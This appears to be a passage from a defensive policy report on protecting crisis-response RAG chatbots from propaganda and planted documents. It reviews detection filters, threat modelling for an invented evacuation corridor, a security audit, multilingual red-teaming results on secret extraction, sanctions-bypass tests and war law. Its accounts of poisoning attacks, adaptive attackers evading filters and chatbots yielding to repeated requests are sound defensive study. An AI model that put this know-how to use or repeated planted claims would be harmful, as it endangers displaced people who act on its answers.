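General chatbots search the open web, so their developers cannot approve every page, but they can block known propaganda sites. GDI tested this on Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim did not clearly change (10 against 13). A trial this small could easily miss a change of ten percentage points, so the list may still have affected agreement.

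The trial shows that blocking a web address does not necessarily stop the model from repeating a claim published there. Another site may have copied the story before the developer blocked the original, or the model may infer from a leading question that the story is true. Blocking also does not fill a data void.

Address lists also tend to focus on covert networks, which may not be the main problem. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources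 as state-affiliated.

Blocking all state-affiliated sites would remove far more propaganda, but also some information people need. A woman who wants to leave an occupied town may need the checkpoint hours that the occupying authorities announce. Showing her the announcement with a label saying who issued it would be more useful than blocking it.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that used the company's ratings of 35,000 publishers to exclude unreliable ones, and gave the model a prepared rebuttal whenever a question or answer matched a known false claim. On 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, the system never repeated the false claims, while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time.

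NewsGuard sells both sets of data. Its test also seems to have used claims its staff had already debunked, so it is better evidence that the data helps systems reject known false claims than that it helps them reject new ones. No database will contain a rebuttal of a road notice invented an hour ago. Even a list of 35,000 publishers will leave out many small outlets in languages such as Somali or Sorani Kurdish. If a system treats "unrated" as "unreliable", speakers of those languages may lose their only local source.

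### How does TRIS filter retrieved documents?

TRIS, the filter that Munir and colleagues built, sits between the search and the language model. It has three layers:

1. Clustering. The software computes new embeddings of the retrieved documents, using a different model from the one used for the search. It sorts the documents into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
2. Structure. The software compares the question with the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. It discards documents that match the question too closely, because many planted texts repeat it to rank highly in the search.
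3. Consistency. A language model answers the question from memory, then checks each document separately against its own answer. It drops a document that strongly contradicts this answer, unless there is evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

The recommended version always uses the first two layers and adds the third only when those two disagree. The researchers tested TRIS on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and 50 documents retrieved.

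| Dataset | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, with TRIS | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack, no defence | Correct under attack, with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

The structural layer produced most of the improvement, cutting attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4% by itself. The first two layers together added only about 12 milliseconds per question. But when the simulated attacker knew about the filter and worded the texts differently, these two layers let 32% of attacks through. Running the third layer on every question reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds each time, so someone with a poor connection might give up before the answer arrived.

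Munir and colleagues no longer claimed that TRIS was better at stopping attacks than two rival defences, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, after tuning those rivals more fairly in small tests. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, which Xu and colleagues found few studies do.

TRIS became unstable when the system retrieved only five documents, because five are too few to sort into reliable groups. Attacks then succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, and at most 17% of answers were correct. This limit matters for a crisis assistant because an agency with a small library may not have even five documents about a particular road.

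The consistency layer also depends on what the model learned in training. It made no judgement on any of ten questions about more recent events, although the other two layers still removed all 30 planted texts. For a question about road conditions this afternoon, the consistency layer would add a delay and probably no protection.

### Does reranking help?

Many systems already have a partial defence, called a reranker. A first search quickly picks out perhaps 100 documents, then the reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each document together, reorders them and passes on the best few. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that rerankers tuned only on ordinary documents sharply reduced the success of known attacks. On the Natural Questions benchmark, one reranker cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73% to 35%, and that of another attack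 from 86% to 3%. Accuracy without an attack rose by four percentage points.

An agency could reasonably add a reranker just to get better answers. But the researchers tuned theirs on 1,000 extra questions from each dataset, and few agencies will have that many in every language they serve.

Texts written with the reranker in mind still changed at least half of the answers on each of the three datasets. Many of the new attacks also succeeded against RobustRAG, which processes each document separately and combines the results, and TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of documents. These two defences increased the time per question from about two seconds to 15 and 10 seconds respectively.

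### When several sources are really one

An assistant could require two or more sources to agree before it repeats a claim. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time about whether a road is open, and that before any reports arrive the road is equally likely to be open or closed. If three sources independently say the road is open, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

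Language models often miss this difference. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
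|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the four models, consistently followed a note about provenance, so it would be unwise to rely on one. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, however, and newer models may do better. Unverified labels can also mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the claim is unverified.

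Limiting how many documents one publisher can contribute helps a little. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when the three copies came from a single outlet. But an operation with many sites, like Pravda, would count as many publishers. The limit could also discard good advice, because an agency may have written most of the documents in its library.

Removing copies before the model reads anything is safer. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. They grouped reports that seemed to derive from one another and showed the model one from each group. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were exact, 14% when they were reworded, and 34% when the rewriter had added invented details. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4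 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Finding the copies is the hard part. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Checking whether a report added any new names worked much better on the machine-written copies but identified only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source. The researchers have no solution for separate outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

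Comparing documents fails when one is honest and five are planted, because a system that goes by the majority will give the attacker's answer. TRIS keeps the largest group of documents, so it could discard the honest one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) proposes checks when documents enter the library, during retrieval and during generation, but it also assumes that planted documents are a minority.

Requiring two independent sources would at least stop the assistant from repeating a claim that only one source had made, but it would also suppress honest reports that no other source had confirmed. If a village radio station were the only outlet reporting a flood, people who relied on the assistant would get no warning. An operator could decide in advance which sources to accept without confirmation on which subjects, such as a known correspondent on conditions at one crossing, because software can't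 judge whether to trust a person by counting documents.

### Tracing an answer to particular words

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, take a different approach. Their method, TRACE, looks for words that push the model strongly towards an answer and recur across several documents. It measures the influence of each token as

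Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂,

where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens in a document, y is a piece of text the model might write next, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ. A high value means that a slight change to the token would greatly change the probability of y.

In the first phase, y is "Yes, the answer is:". The software finds the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It treats any phrase that appears in at least four documents as suspect. In the second phase, it repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase as y. If the same influential tokens appear in at least three documents, it raises an alert.

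With these settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average across three small models and the three datasets Munir and colleagues used, and gave false alarms on 13% of questions without an attack. It took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on the third. The alert often includes the attacker's intended answer, which helps staff see what to check.

TRACE looks for coordination, but honest sources can look coordinated when they agree. On 17 sets of documents in which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, false alarms rose to 39%. TRACE is not designed to catch a single planted document. It also ignores words from the question, so it would ignore "open" when somebody asks whether a road is open. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to true-or-false questions. TRACE also requires access to the model's internal calculations,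 so an agency would generally have to run an open model itself.

*RAGuard* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim that needs no gradients. The system answers once with all the retrieved documents, then again with each document left out in turn. If the answer changes when one document is missing, that document was probably decisive. With five documents, the model has to write six answers. Two planted documents that make the same claim could both go undetected, because leaving out either one might not change the answer. A decisive document may also be the correct one, such as the first notice that a bridge has collapsed.

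### When should the assistant decline to answer?

The model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. In He's experiment, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The system would do better to base the decision on the documents, for example by abstaining when no current notice exists or when two approved notices disagree.

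An attacker could exploit the second rule by planting one contradictory notice to stop the assistant from giving directions for an evacuation route. A strict rule therefore makes false directions less likely but makes it easier for an attacker to block true ones. As with rumours, the right balance depends on how long the person asking can safely wait.

When a system refuses to answer, the user loses less if the refusal includes the last confirmed information, as an interim answer to a rumour does, and a number to call. The software should copy the date and source from the document's record, because models can get them wrong. One test included two questions about which official document a value came from, and the system never named the right one.

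### Human review and correction

Reviewers can catch false answers that software misses, provided they have time and a way to check. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day and planted documents affect ten of the answers. At TRACE's average detection and false-alarm rates, staff would receive about nine true alerts and 1,315 false ones. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 66 hours of staff time a day. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screening step.

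Reviewing every answer avoids the false alarms but creates a queue. A moderator who averages three minutes per answer can check 20 an hour. In a standard queueing model, with questions arriving at random and checks varying in length, the average wait before a check begins is 27 minutes at 18 questions an hour and 57 minutes at 19. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. A moderator who keeps up in an ordinary week could therefore fall hours behind on the first day of an attack, when delay is most dangerous.

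Staff can shorten the queue by reviewing only answers where a mistake could get someone hurt or robbed. He similarly recommends human checks for safety-critical values. An answer about clinic hours from a current, approved article could go out immediately, while one about a road near the front would wait for someone who can phone the area.

When staff find a false answer, they have to trace it to the document responsible. Xu and colleagues list two research methods for this, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*. Chen and colleagues point out that RAGForensics works only after somebody has noticed the bad answer. In their tests, RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds per question, which is slow for live use but acceptable in an investigation.

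Deleting the document may not be enough, because its content could survive in saved answers, a partner's copy or a graph like the one in He's system. Staff should ask the assistant the original question again, in every language it offers, and find out what else the same source supplied.

Operators also need to reach the people who received the false answer. An operator can message them directly only if it has kept their contact details and some record of what they asked. If it deleted those records to protect users, it can publish a dated correction and show it to anyone who asks about the same place, but someone who has already set out may never see it.

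## How would an operator write a threat model for a crisis assistant?

Few aid agencies could afford every defence described so far, and some interfere with each other. A threat model helps an operator decide what to pay for first. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) describes a method with five stages. The operator defines what the system is for, breaks it into components, identifies how somebody could attack each one, scores the risks, then adds controls and scores the risks again. If the remaining risk is too high, the operator repeats the process.

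Their example is an office assistant that answers employees' questions about company policies and manuals. A crisis assistant serves strangers who may act on an answer within the hour, so its operator has to think harder about who would want to mislead them and how badly they could get hurt. The operator has to work out, in order, what to protect, who might attack, what each attacker can reach, what harm could follow, which controls to apply and what risk remains.

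### An invented evacuation corridor

Suppose an aid agency runs a WhatsApp assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day from people in and around a besieged town. The two armies have agreed that civilians may leave along one road between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. A partner organisation publishes notices about this corridor, and the agency's software copies them into the assistant's knowledge base. The agency, the town and the figures are invented.

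The agency starts with what it needs to protect. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) considers threats to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of a chatbot at NIST, the US standards institute. For the corridor, integrity means that the assistant gives the right road, date and hours. Confidentiality means that nobody else learns who is planning to leave, or when. Availability means that people get an answer before the corridor opens. These aims can conflict, so the agency should rank them in advance. It might decide that a late answer about the corridor is better than a wrong one, but that last week's clinic hours are better than no answer.

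NIST's chatbot is safer partly because of who uses it. Only trusted staff can reach it, through a private network, and Booth and colleagues assume that NIST researchers would notice a misleading answer. A crisis assistant has neither protection. The NIST chatbot also checks whether the retrieved documents support each answer before showing it. This check can catch an answer the model made up, but not one based on a planted notice.

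The agency then considers each possible attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which NIST (2025) uses to classify attackers in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The besieging army may want to control when civilians leave. It can hack the partner or threaten an employee's family, and it knows the real hours because it negotiated them. A trafficker wants people travelling alone, and can pay a volunteer for information about where they wait. A fraudster wants money and needs to know little more than what the agency's bot looks like.

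Staff can find out what each attacker can reach by following a notice from the partner's office to the user's phone and listing everyone who could change it on the way. Ward and Harguess treat insiders separately because, unlike outsiders, they don't have to spend time learning how the system works and finding a way in. An insider may also do damage by accident, for example by uploading a forged corridor notice that a colleague forwarded from Telegram.

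Outsiders can learn a lot from public documents. MITRE ATLAS (2026), an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI, lists identifying a RAG system's sources as a separate technique. An agency that names its partners on its website, as users and donors may reasonably expect, also shows attackers which organisations to hack.

### Checking the model against public lists

Public lists can help staff notice attacks they have overlooked. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a community that publishes security guidance, used thousands of real incidents to compile its latest list of the ten main risks to applications that use language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, data and model poisoning fifth, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power or money) sixth, misinformation seventh, and weaknesses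 in embeddings and search ninth.

The ten categories all concern an operator's own application, so none covers fake bots run by impostors. An agency that worked only from this list could therefore leave them out of its threat model.

ATLAS does include impersonation, and it labels each technique by the strength of the evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as meaning that a technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means the evidence is stronger, and "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The 2026 edition labels impersonation Realized, RAG poisoning Demonstrated, and flooding a system with junk to waste reviewers' time Feasible. This roughly matches the evidence on crisis services, where impostors are common and the other two attacks have so far been seen mostly in the laboratory. However, the labels cover AI systems of every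 kind and don't measure how likely an attack on one agency is or how many people it could hurt.

### Three attackers and three entry points

The table applies all this to the corridor. Each cell gives the likeliest harm and the first control the agency should pay for.

| Attacker | Sources | Channel | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A false opening time sends families towards gunfire. *Staff phone somebody at the road before approving a notice.* | A fake bot directs people to a place the army has chosen. *Publish one official address and a hotline number.* | A flood of questions delays answers before the corridor opens. *Prepare a corridor message that needs no model.* |
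| Trafficker | A planted listing for free transport delivers people to the trafficker. *List only transport that staff have checked in person.* | A fake adviser collects names and meeting points. *Tell users that the agency never arranges pick-ups by message.* | Suggested questions reveal where a crowd will gather. *Never show users what others are asking.* |
| Fraudster | A planted page sells corridor permits. *State in every corridor answer that passage is free.* | A copied bot takes card details. *Tell users that the agency never asks for them.* | Somebody uses the assistant for unrelated work at the agency's expense. *Cap each user's costs, then switch to prewritten answers.* |

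None of these controls requires a better language model, and several only add a sentence to a reply. The most dangerous threat, a state planting a false opening time, also has the least dependable control, because the person at the road may have no signal or may be speaking while a soldier stands beside them.

Even if every control works, a genuine notice can lead people into danger, as with the appeal to leave El Fasher for Qarni. The agency has to decide whether to recommend the corridor at all, or only report who has promised what and when somebody last used the road safely.

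### Why a risk score can mislead

Ward and Harguess score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. For poisoning, a likelihood of 6.63 and an impact of 3 give 19.88, which they class as high. With controls in place, they put the likelihood at 4.63 and the impact at 1.5, for a low score of 6.94. These are their own estimates for a generic system. They did not attack a real one, but they recommend that others do so to check whether the controls work.

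Halving the impact would be hard to justify for a crisis assistant. Screening documents makes a false notice less likely to get in, but one that does get in can still send people down a road that is just as dangerous. If the impact had stayed at 3, the score would have fallen by 30%, to about 13.9, instead of by 65%. Ward and Harguess mainly discuss damage to privacy, finances, reputation and operations, so the agency would have to add injury and death.

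### How many people would a false notice misdirect?

A rough count of people is more useful than a score. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 daily questions concern the corridor, a false notice makes 30% of those answers wrong, and 20% of the people who receive a wrong answer act on it:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 12 people a day.

If questions arrive evenly and staff stop the false answers after six hours, three people will have acted on them. If staff take 48 hours, 24 people will have done so.

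The calculation multiplies its assumptions, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The assumptions that matter most are therefore the ones that could be furthest from the truth. The next table changes one assumption at a time, over a range that is also a guess, and keeps the others as above, with detection after 24 hours.

| Assumption | Low value | People misdirected | High value | People misdirected |
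|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions about the corridor | 0.5% | 3 | 20% | 120 |
| Share of those answers that are wrong | 5% | 2 | 90% | 36 |
| Share of recipients who act | 5% | 3 | 60% | 36 |
| Time until detection | 1 hour | 0.5 | 72 hours | 36 |

The share of questions about the corridor could vary most, because it may jump within an hour of an announcement. The agency can't control that, but it can influence how quickly staff detect a false answer. Software could ask the assistant the corridor question every 15 minutes and alert staff if the reply differs from the approved notice. This check would not catch a false notice that staff had approved, so somebody also needs to keep phoning people on the road.

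Questions also don't arrive evenly. If half of the day's corridor questions came in the first three hours after the false notice appeared, about seven people would be misdirected before detection at six hours, instead of three. The calculation leaves out travelling companions. If each person who asked travelled with three relatives, 12 misdirected people a day would become 48.

Fast detection deserves a higher priority than a security specialist might give it. Ward and Harguess rank controls by how much trouble they cause an attacker, which puts incident response in the bottom layer. In the corridor example, cutting detection time from 48 hours to 6 spares 21 of the 24 people without making the attack harder.

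An average of 12 victims a day also hides the connection between them. A planted notice would send them down the same road at the same hour, perhaps with hundreds of others they had told about it.

An average can hide the difference between frequent small harms and a rare disaster. One assistant might misdirect one person a day, each of whom has a 1% chance of being killed. Another might make no dangerous mistakes in a normal year, but have a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 365 people. Both cause an average of 3.65 deaths a year. After five years, there is a 95% chance that the second assistant has killed nobody, so its record would probably look much better. A risk score has the same weakness, because a likelihood of 8 and an impact of 2 give the same result as a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 8.

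The agency should therefore set a separate limit on the worst case. It could require staff to call someone at the road again each time the assistant has directed 50 people there. At 200 corridor questions a day, staff would make about four calls. If a surge brought 2,000 questions in a day, they would have to make 40, and the assistant might have to withhold directions between calls.

### What an outside audit can find

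In 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits examined Ask Astro, an open-source RAG chatbot that answers technical questions about a software product. Ask Astro was a demonstration that other developers were likely to copy. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* reports four problems:

- High severity: the system had no process for removing a document after its source had disappeared. Someone could post false text on a forum, wait for the software to import it and then delete the post, which would hide it from the forum's moderators but not from the chatbot.
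- Medium severity: a bug in the database software could expose private documents if a public chatbot and an internal one shared a database.
- Low severity: mistakes in the import software allowed an outsider to forge a whole discussion, including posts that seemed to come from official staff.
- Low severity: a user could make the model write far too much while it was rewording a question, which would run up costs.

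Only the last of these involved manipulating the language model. The others were in the ordinary software around it, so an agency that tested only the chatbot's replies might never find them. Developers have since fixed the database bug and the forgery problem, but a new crisis assistant could easily have similar faults.

The severity ratings would change in a war. Forged authorship matters little in a discussion of software, but a corridor notice that seems to come from the agency's own staff could get people killed. The deletion problem would also be serious, because the next scheduled copy of the partner's website would not remove a false notice that the partner had taken down.

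Trail of Bits recommends automatically deleting a document once a moderator removes its source. It also advises the operator's own staff to keep reviewing the database, because outside moderators may have other priorities. Ask Astro treated forum posts as equal in authority to official documentation. In the corridor example, an assistant that did the same would give a stranger's report as much weight as a notice confirmed by phone.

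### Testing in the languages people use

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, recommend testing the whole application, because its search, instructions and filters can all change how the model behaves. At Singapore's government technology agency, they prepared 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more complex ones to test two public-facing chatbots. They suggest counting refusals as a practical sign of safety but warn that safety scores don't measure usefulness, so the agency running the crisis assistant should also count how many ordinary questions about the corridor go unanswered.

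A chatbot that passes a test in English may fail it in another language. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries, who tried to extract secrets from simulated chatbots in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
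|---|---|---|
| Disguising the intent through wording or choice of language | 48% | 59% |
| Changing the spelling or encoding of words | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

English was not consistently safer than the regional languages, which did much worse in one row and better in another. In the most striking case, a tester obtained the secret on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English, though this is one tester's result with one chatbot. Methods that worked in Vietnamese worked less well in Malay, which suggests that an agency can't rely on tests in Arabic to show that a chatbot is safe in Somali.

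The testers were looking for leaked secrets, and the chatbots ran on two fairly small open models, so the exercise doesn't show that a crisis assistant would give more false directions in Khmer. Its finding about inconsistency is more likely to apply to a crisis assistant. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary of the exercise, reports that the same prompt sometimes produced a refusal and sometimes a leak.

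IMDA recommends running each test repeatedly, involving native speakers and trying messages that mix languages. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes how testers questioned a Thai bank's staff-benefits chatbot in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. In one of the Thai tests, the chatbot named particular shares in a reply that could be taken as investment advice. People asking about the corridor may likewise write Arabic in Latin letters or use another language's name for a village.

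Testers need to repeat a question many times to rule out a rare mistake. If an assistant answers the corridor question correctly 20 times out of 20, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, or 15,000 answers for ten questions in five languages.

People can't read that many replies every day, but automatic grading has problems too. Booth and colleagues had a language model grade answers to about 100 test questions, and it often gave some credit to empty replies. They concluded that automatic grading could not yet replace rigorous human assessment. A language model had also drafted the test questions, and most were too vague. The agency could instead take its questions from a rumour log and have software compare each reply with the approved road and hours. Fluent speakers could then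 read every mismatch and a sample of the other replies.

### The incident plan

Ward and Harguess advise operators to rehearse a plan for assigning responsibilities, isolating whatever the attacker has compromised and restoring it from a backup. The operator of a crisis assistant also has to plan how to help people who have already set out on its advice.

The agency should agree in advance on when to suspend the assistant's answers about the corridor. Reasonable triggers include a report from the road that it is closed, a conflict between two approved notices, and being unable to reach anyone who can confirm that morning's hours. The person on duty must be able to suspend answers without a manager's approval, because finding a manager at night could take hours. Anyone who asks about the corridor should then receive a prewritten interim answer. The assistant can keep answering other questions,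 unless the suspect source also supplied those answers.

An army that wants to keep civilians in the town could exploit these triggers by falsely reporting a closure every morning. Checking each report before suspending answers would defeat this tactic, but people might walk into danger in the meantime. A safer rule would be to suspend answers first and then give staff an hour to confirm or dismiss the report. A false alarm would delay about eight answers on an ordinary day and many more in a surge, when the agency would need extra people on the phones.

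Six hours after a false notice appeared, about 50 people would have asked about the corridor, 15 would have received a wrong answer and three would have acted on it. The agency should message all 50, because working out which 15 were misinformed takes time. The message should begin with the current facts and when staff confirmed them, then tell people on the road where to stop or turn back. Some people on the road will have no signal, and others will have heard the false hours from a neighbour, but local radio and partner staff along the route may reach them.

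To send those 50 messages, the agency needs a record of who asked, and that record carries the same risks as any query log. It could keep only phone numbers and topics, and delete them after two days. Or it could keep no list and message every user in the area, which would protect those 50 people's plans but might alarm thousands of others.

Before deleting the false notice, staff should save a copy of it, along with records of when it arrived, who approved it, which answers used it, and which model and instructions were running. NIST's chatbot was a poor example of this in June 2025, when Booth and colleagues were still considering whether to expand its security logging. Staff also need the arrival time to choose which backup to restore, because any backup made after the notice arrived will contain it too.

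The agency can let the model answer corridor questions again once staff have found out how the notice got in, removed every copy and confirmed the current hours with somebody at the road. They should first repeat the original questions in every language. Ward and Harguess recommend releasing changes to a small group and returning to the earlier version if something goes wrong. The agency could similarly have a moderator check every corridor answer on the first day, which would take ten hours for 200 questions at three minutes each. If staff never find out how the notice got in, they can keep using prewritten messages for the corridor while the model handles less dangerous subjects.

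## What does the law forbid, and who has to act?

No treaty forbids an army to lie to civilians, but planting a false corridor notice in an aid agency's library may still be a crime, depending on what the army intends the notice to achieve and what its soldiers do next.

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) binds armed forces, organised armed groups and people whose acts are connected with the fighting. Ordinary criminal law usually applies to a thief who merely takes advantage of a war.

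The law of armed conflict permits a good deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists misinformation, camouflage and decoys among lawful ruses of war. An army may broadcast fake orders to confuse enemy troops. It may also exaggerate its victories, since no rule bans propaganda as such. But a ruse is unlawful if it breaks another rule of armed conflict.

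### Rules that false information can break

Both 1977 protocols ban acts or threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and Protocol II extends the ban to civil wars. In the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, appeal judges held in 2006 that prosecutors did not have to prove that civilians were terrified.

It is less clear when a false message counts as a threat. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts for a NATO-accredited centre, takes a narrow view. In its example, a false tweet about a deadly epidemic does not break the rule, even if it is meant to cause panic, because it is neither an attack nor a threat of one. For the same reason, the false radiation warning in Ukraine's air-alert app probably did not break the rule either. A false air-raid warning is harder to classify, because it comes close to a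 threat if the sender's side has bombers.

States also may not encourage violations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, treats this as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken this rule by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual that encouraged unlawful acts. A post telling fighters to attack a communal kitchen would be a clear violation, but if it only accused the staff of helping the enemy, as in Shambat, lawyers could dispute what the author expected readers to do.

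Article 57 of Protocol I requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law found that this duty applies in civil wars too. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers a Telegram post. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes military operations as movements and other activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". A false notice that clears a road for tanks fits that description fairly well, but an article that a contractor in Moscow publishes hoping a chatbot will find it hardly fits.

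Warring parties must also let impartial aid through and must respect and protect relief workers. Stopping a convoy without good reason breaks this rule, but it is disputed whether a lie that keeps refugees away from a clinic also does. Such a lie can stop aid as effectively as a checkpoint, but a broad ban on harmful statements about aid agencies could catch honest criticism of them.

The rules on the Red Cross emblem are the easiest to apply. Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention bans anyone, including private individuals, from using the emblem, the name "Red Cross" or imitations of either without authorisation at any time. Governments must pass laws to enforce this. Protocol I separately bans unauthorised use of the UN emblem. A charity such as ACTED has no equivalent protection and must rely on trademark and fraud law.

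### A false safe route

Suppose an army issues a notice directing families down a road where its soldiers then shoot them. Deliberately shooting civilians is a war crime with or without a notice, but the notice is evidence that somebody planned it. If the army directs the families down the road to shield its vehicles, it breaks Article 51 of Protocol I, which forbids directing civilians' movements for that purpose.

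Carelessness is much harder to punish than deliberate deception. If commanders promised safety without checking the route, prosecutors could cite the duty of constant care, but breaching that duty is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court. Internal orders might show whether the appeal to leave El Fasher for Qarni was careless or deliberately misleading. If a notice was planted, a copy saved by an aid agency could also help investigators.

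### A copied aid bot

Whether a copied bot is illegal depends on what its operator copies and why. If Russian intelligence ran the copies of Ukraine's Main Intelligence Bot, collecting the data may have been a lawful ruse, because the 1907 Hague Regulations permit armies to use deception and gather information about the enemy. Torturing or murdering the informants would still be a crime. A copy of a Red Cross bot breaks the rules protecting the Red Cross emblem even if its operator never uses the data.

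Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or property or cause somebody to lose it, even if nobody believes the statement. The Act also covers false statements submitted to a machine that responds without human involvement, so a fraudster who plants a false page offering resettlement places for a fee in an assistant's knowledge base could be guilty before any refugee reads it. But a false road notice is not fraud under this Act unless somebody stands to gain or lose money or property by it.

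The UN Trafficking Protocol, adopted in 2000, defines trafficking by an act, a means and a purpose. The act can be recruiting, transporting or harbouring someone, and the means can be force, abduction, fraud or deception. The purpose is exploitation, such as forced labour or prostitution. If a fake adviser recruits a woman by promising her a hotel job and intends to force her into prostitution, all three elements are present, even if police intervene before she arrives. Her agreement to travel does not matter, because the recruiter deceived her. If the victim is a child, prosecutors do not have to prove deception.

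Someone who sells an invented resettlement place and disappears commits fraud but not trafficking, because no exploitation follows. An agency that finds a fake bot should therefore save the promises about jobs and transport as well as the payment page, since those promises may be the only evidence of what the operator meant to do with people.

### Political propaganda in a chatbot

A false story about a prime minister breaks none of these rules of war, whether it appears on a website or in a chatbot. The Russian announcement about Volnoye was probably lawful too. Some of the most dangerous answers a crisis assistant can give may therefore come from lies that the law of armed conflict allows.

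European Union sanctions go further, because they restrict particular outlets regardless of what they publish. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU barred companies from broadcasting RT and Sputnik by any means, or helping others to do so. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) reports that hosting sanctioned outlets' content for EU audiences is illegal but common on social media. According to Science Feedback, the European Commission clarified in May 2024 that the sanctions also bar making such content available through search engines.

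Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, tested six chatbots in June and August 2026 by asking for news from sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts. Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but gave in after repeated requests. Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026) reports that Meta AI refused and cited the sanctions, which the group called proof that a chatbot can comply.

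That proof is limited. A chatbot can easily recognise a request that names RT, but RT's text on one of the many sites in the Pravda network is much harder to spot, as is a claim the model learned in training. The testers also asked for the banned outlets, whereas a refugee who asks about a border crossing does not know that a sanctioned source may supply the answer.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer counts as broadcasting. A link with long excerpts looks much like the distribution that the sanctions forbid. It is less clear whether they cover a paraphrase, and even less clear whether they cover a claim recalled from training data without a source. The same uncertainty applies to the answers in Nilsson-Julien's July report, which repeated claims from Prigozhin's fake rights group. Endorsing a sanctioned group's claim may mislead people more than linking to its website,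 but the ban's wording covers the link more easily.

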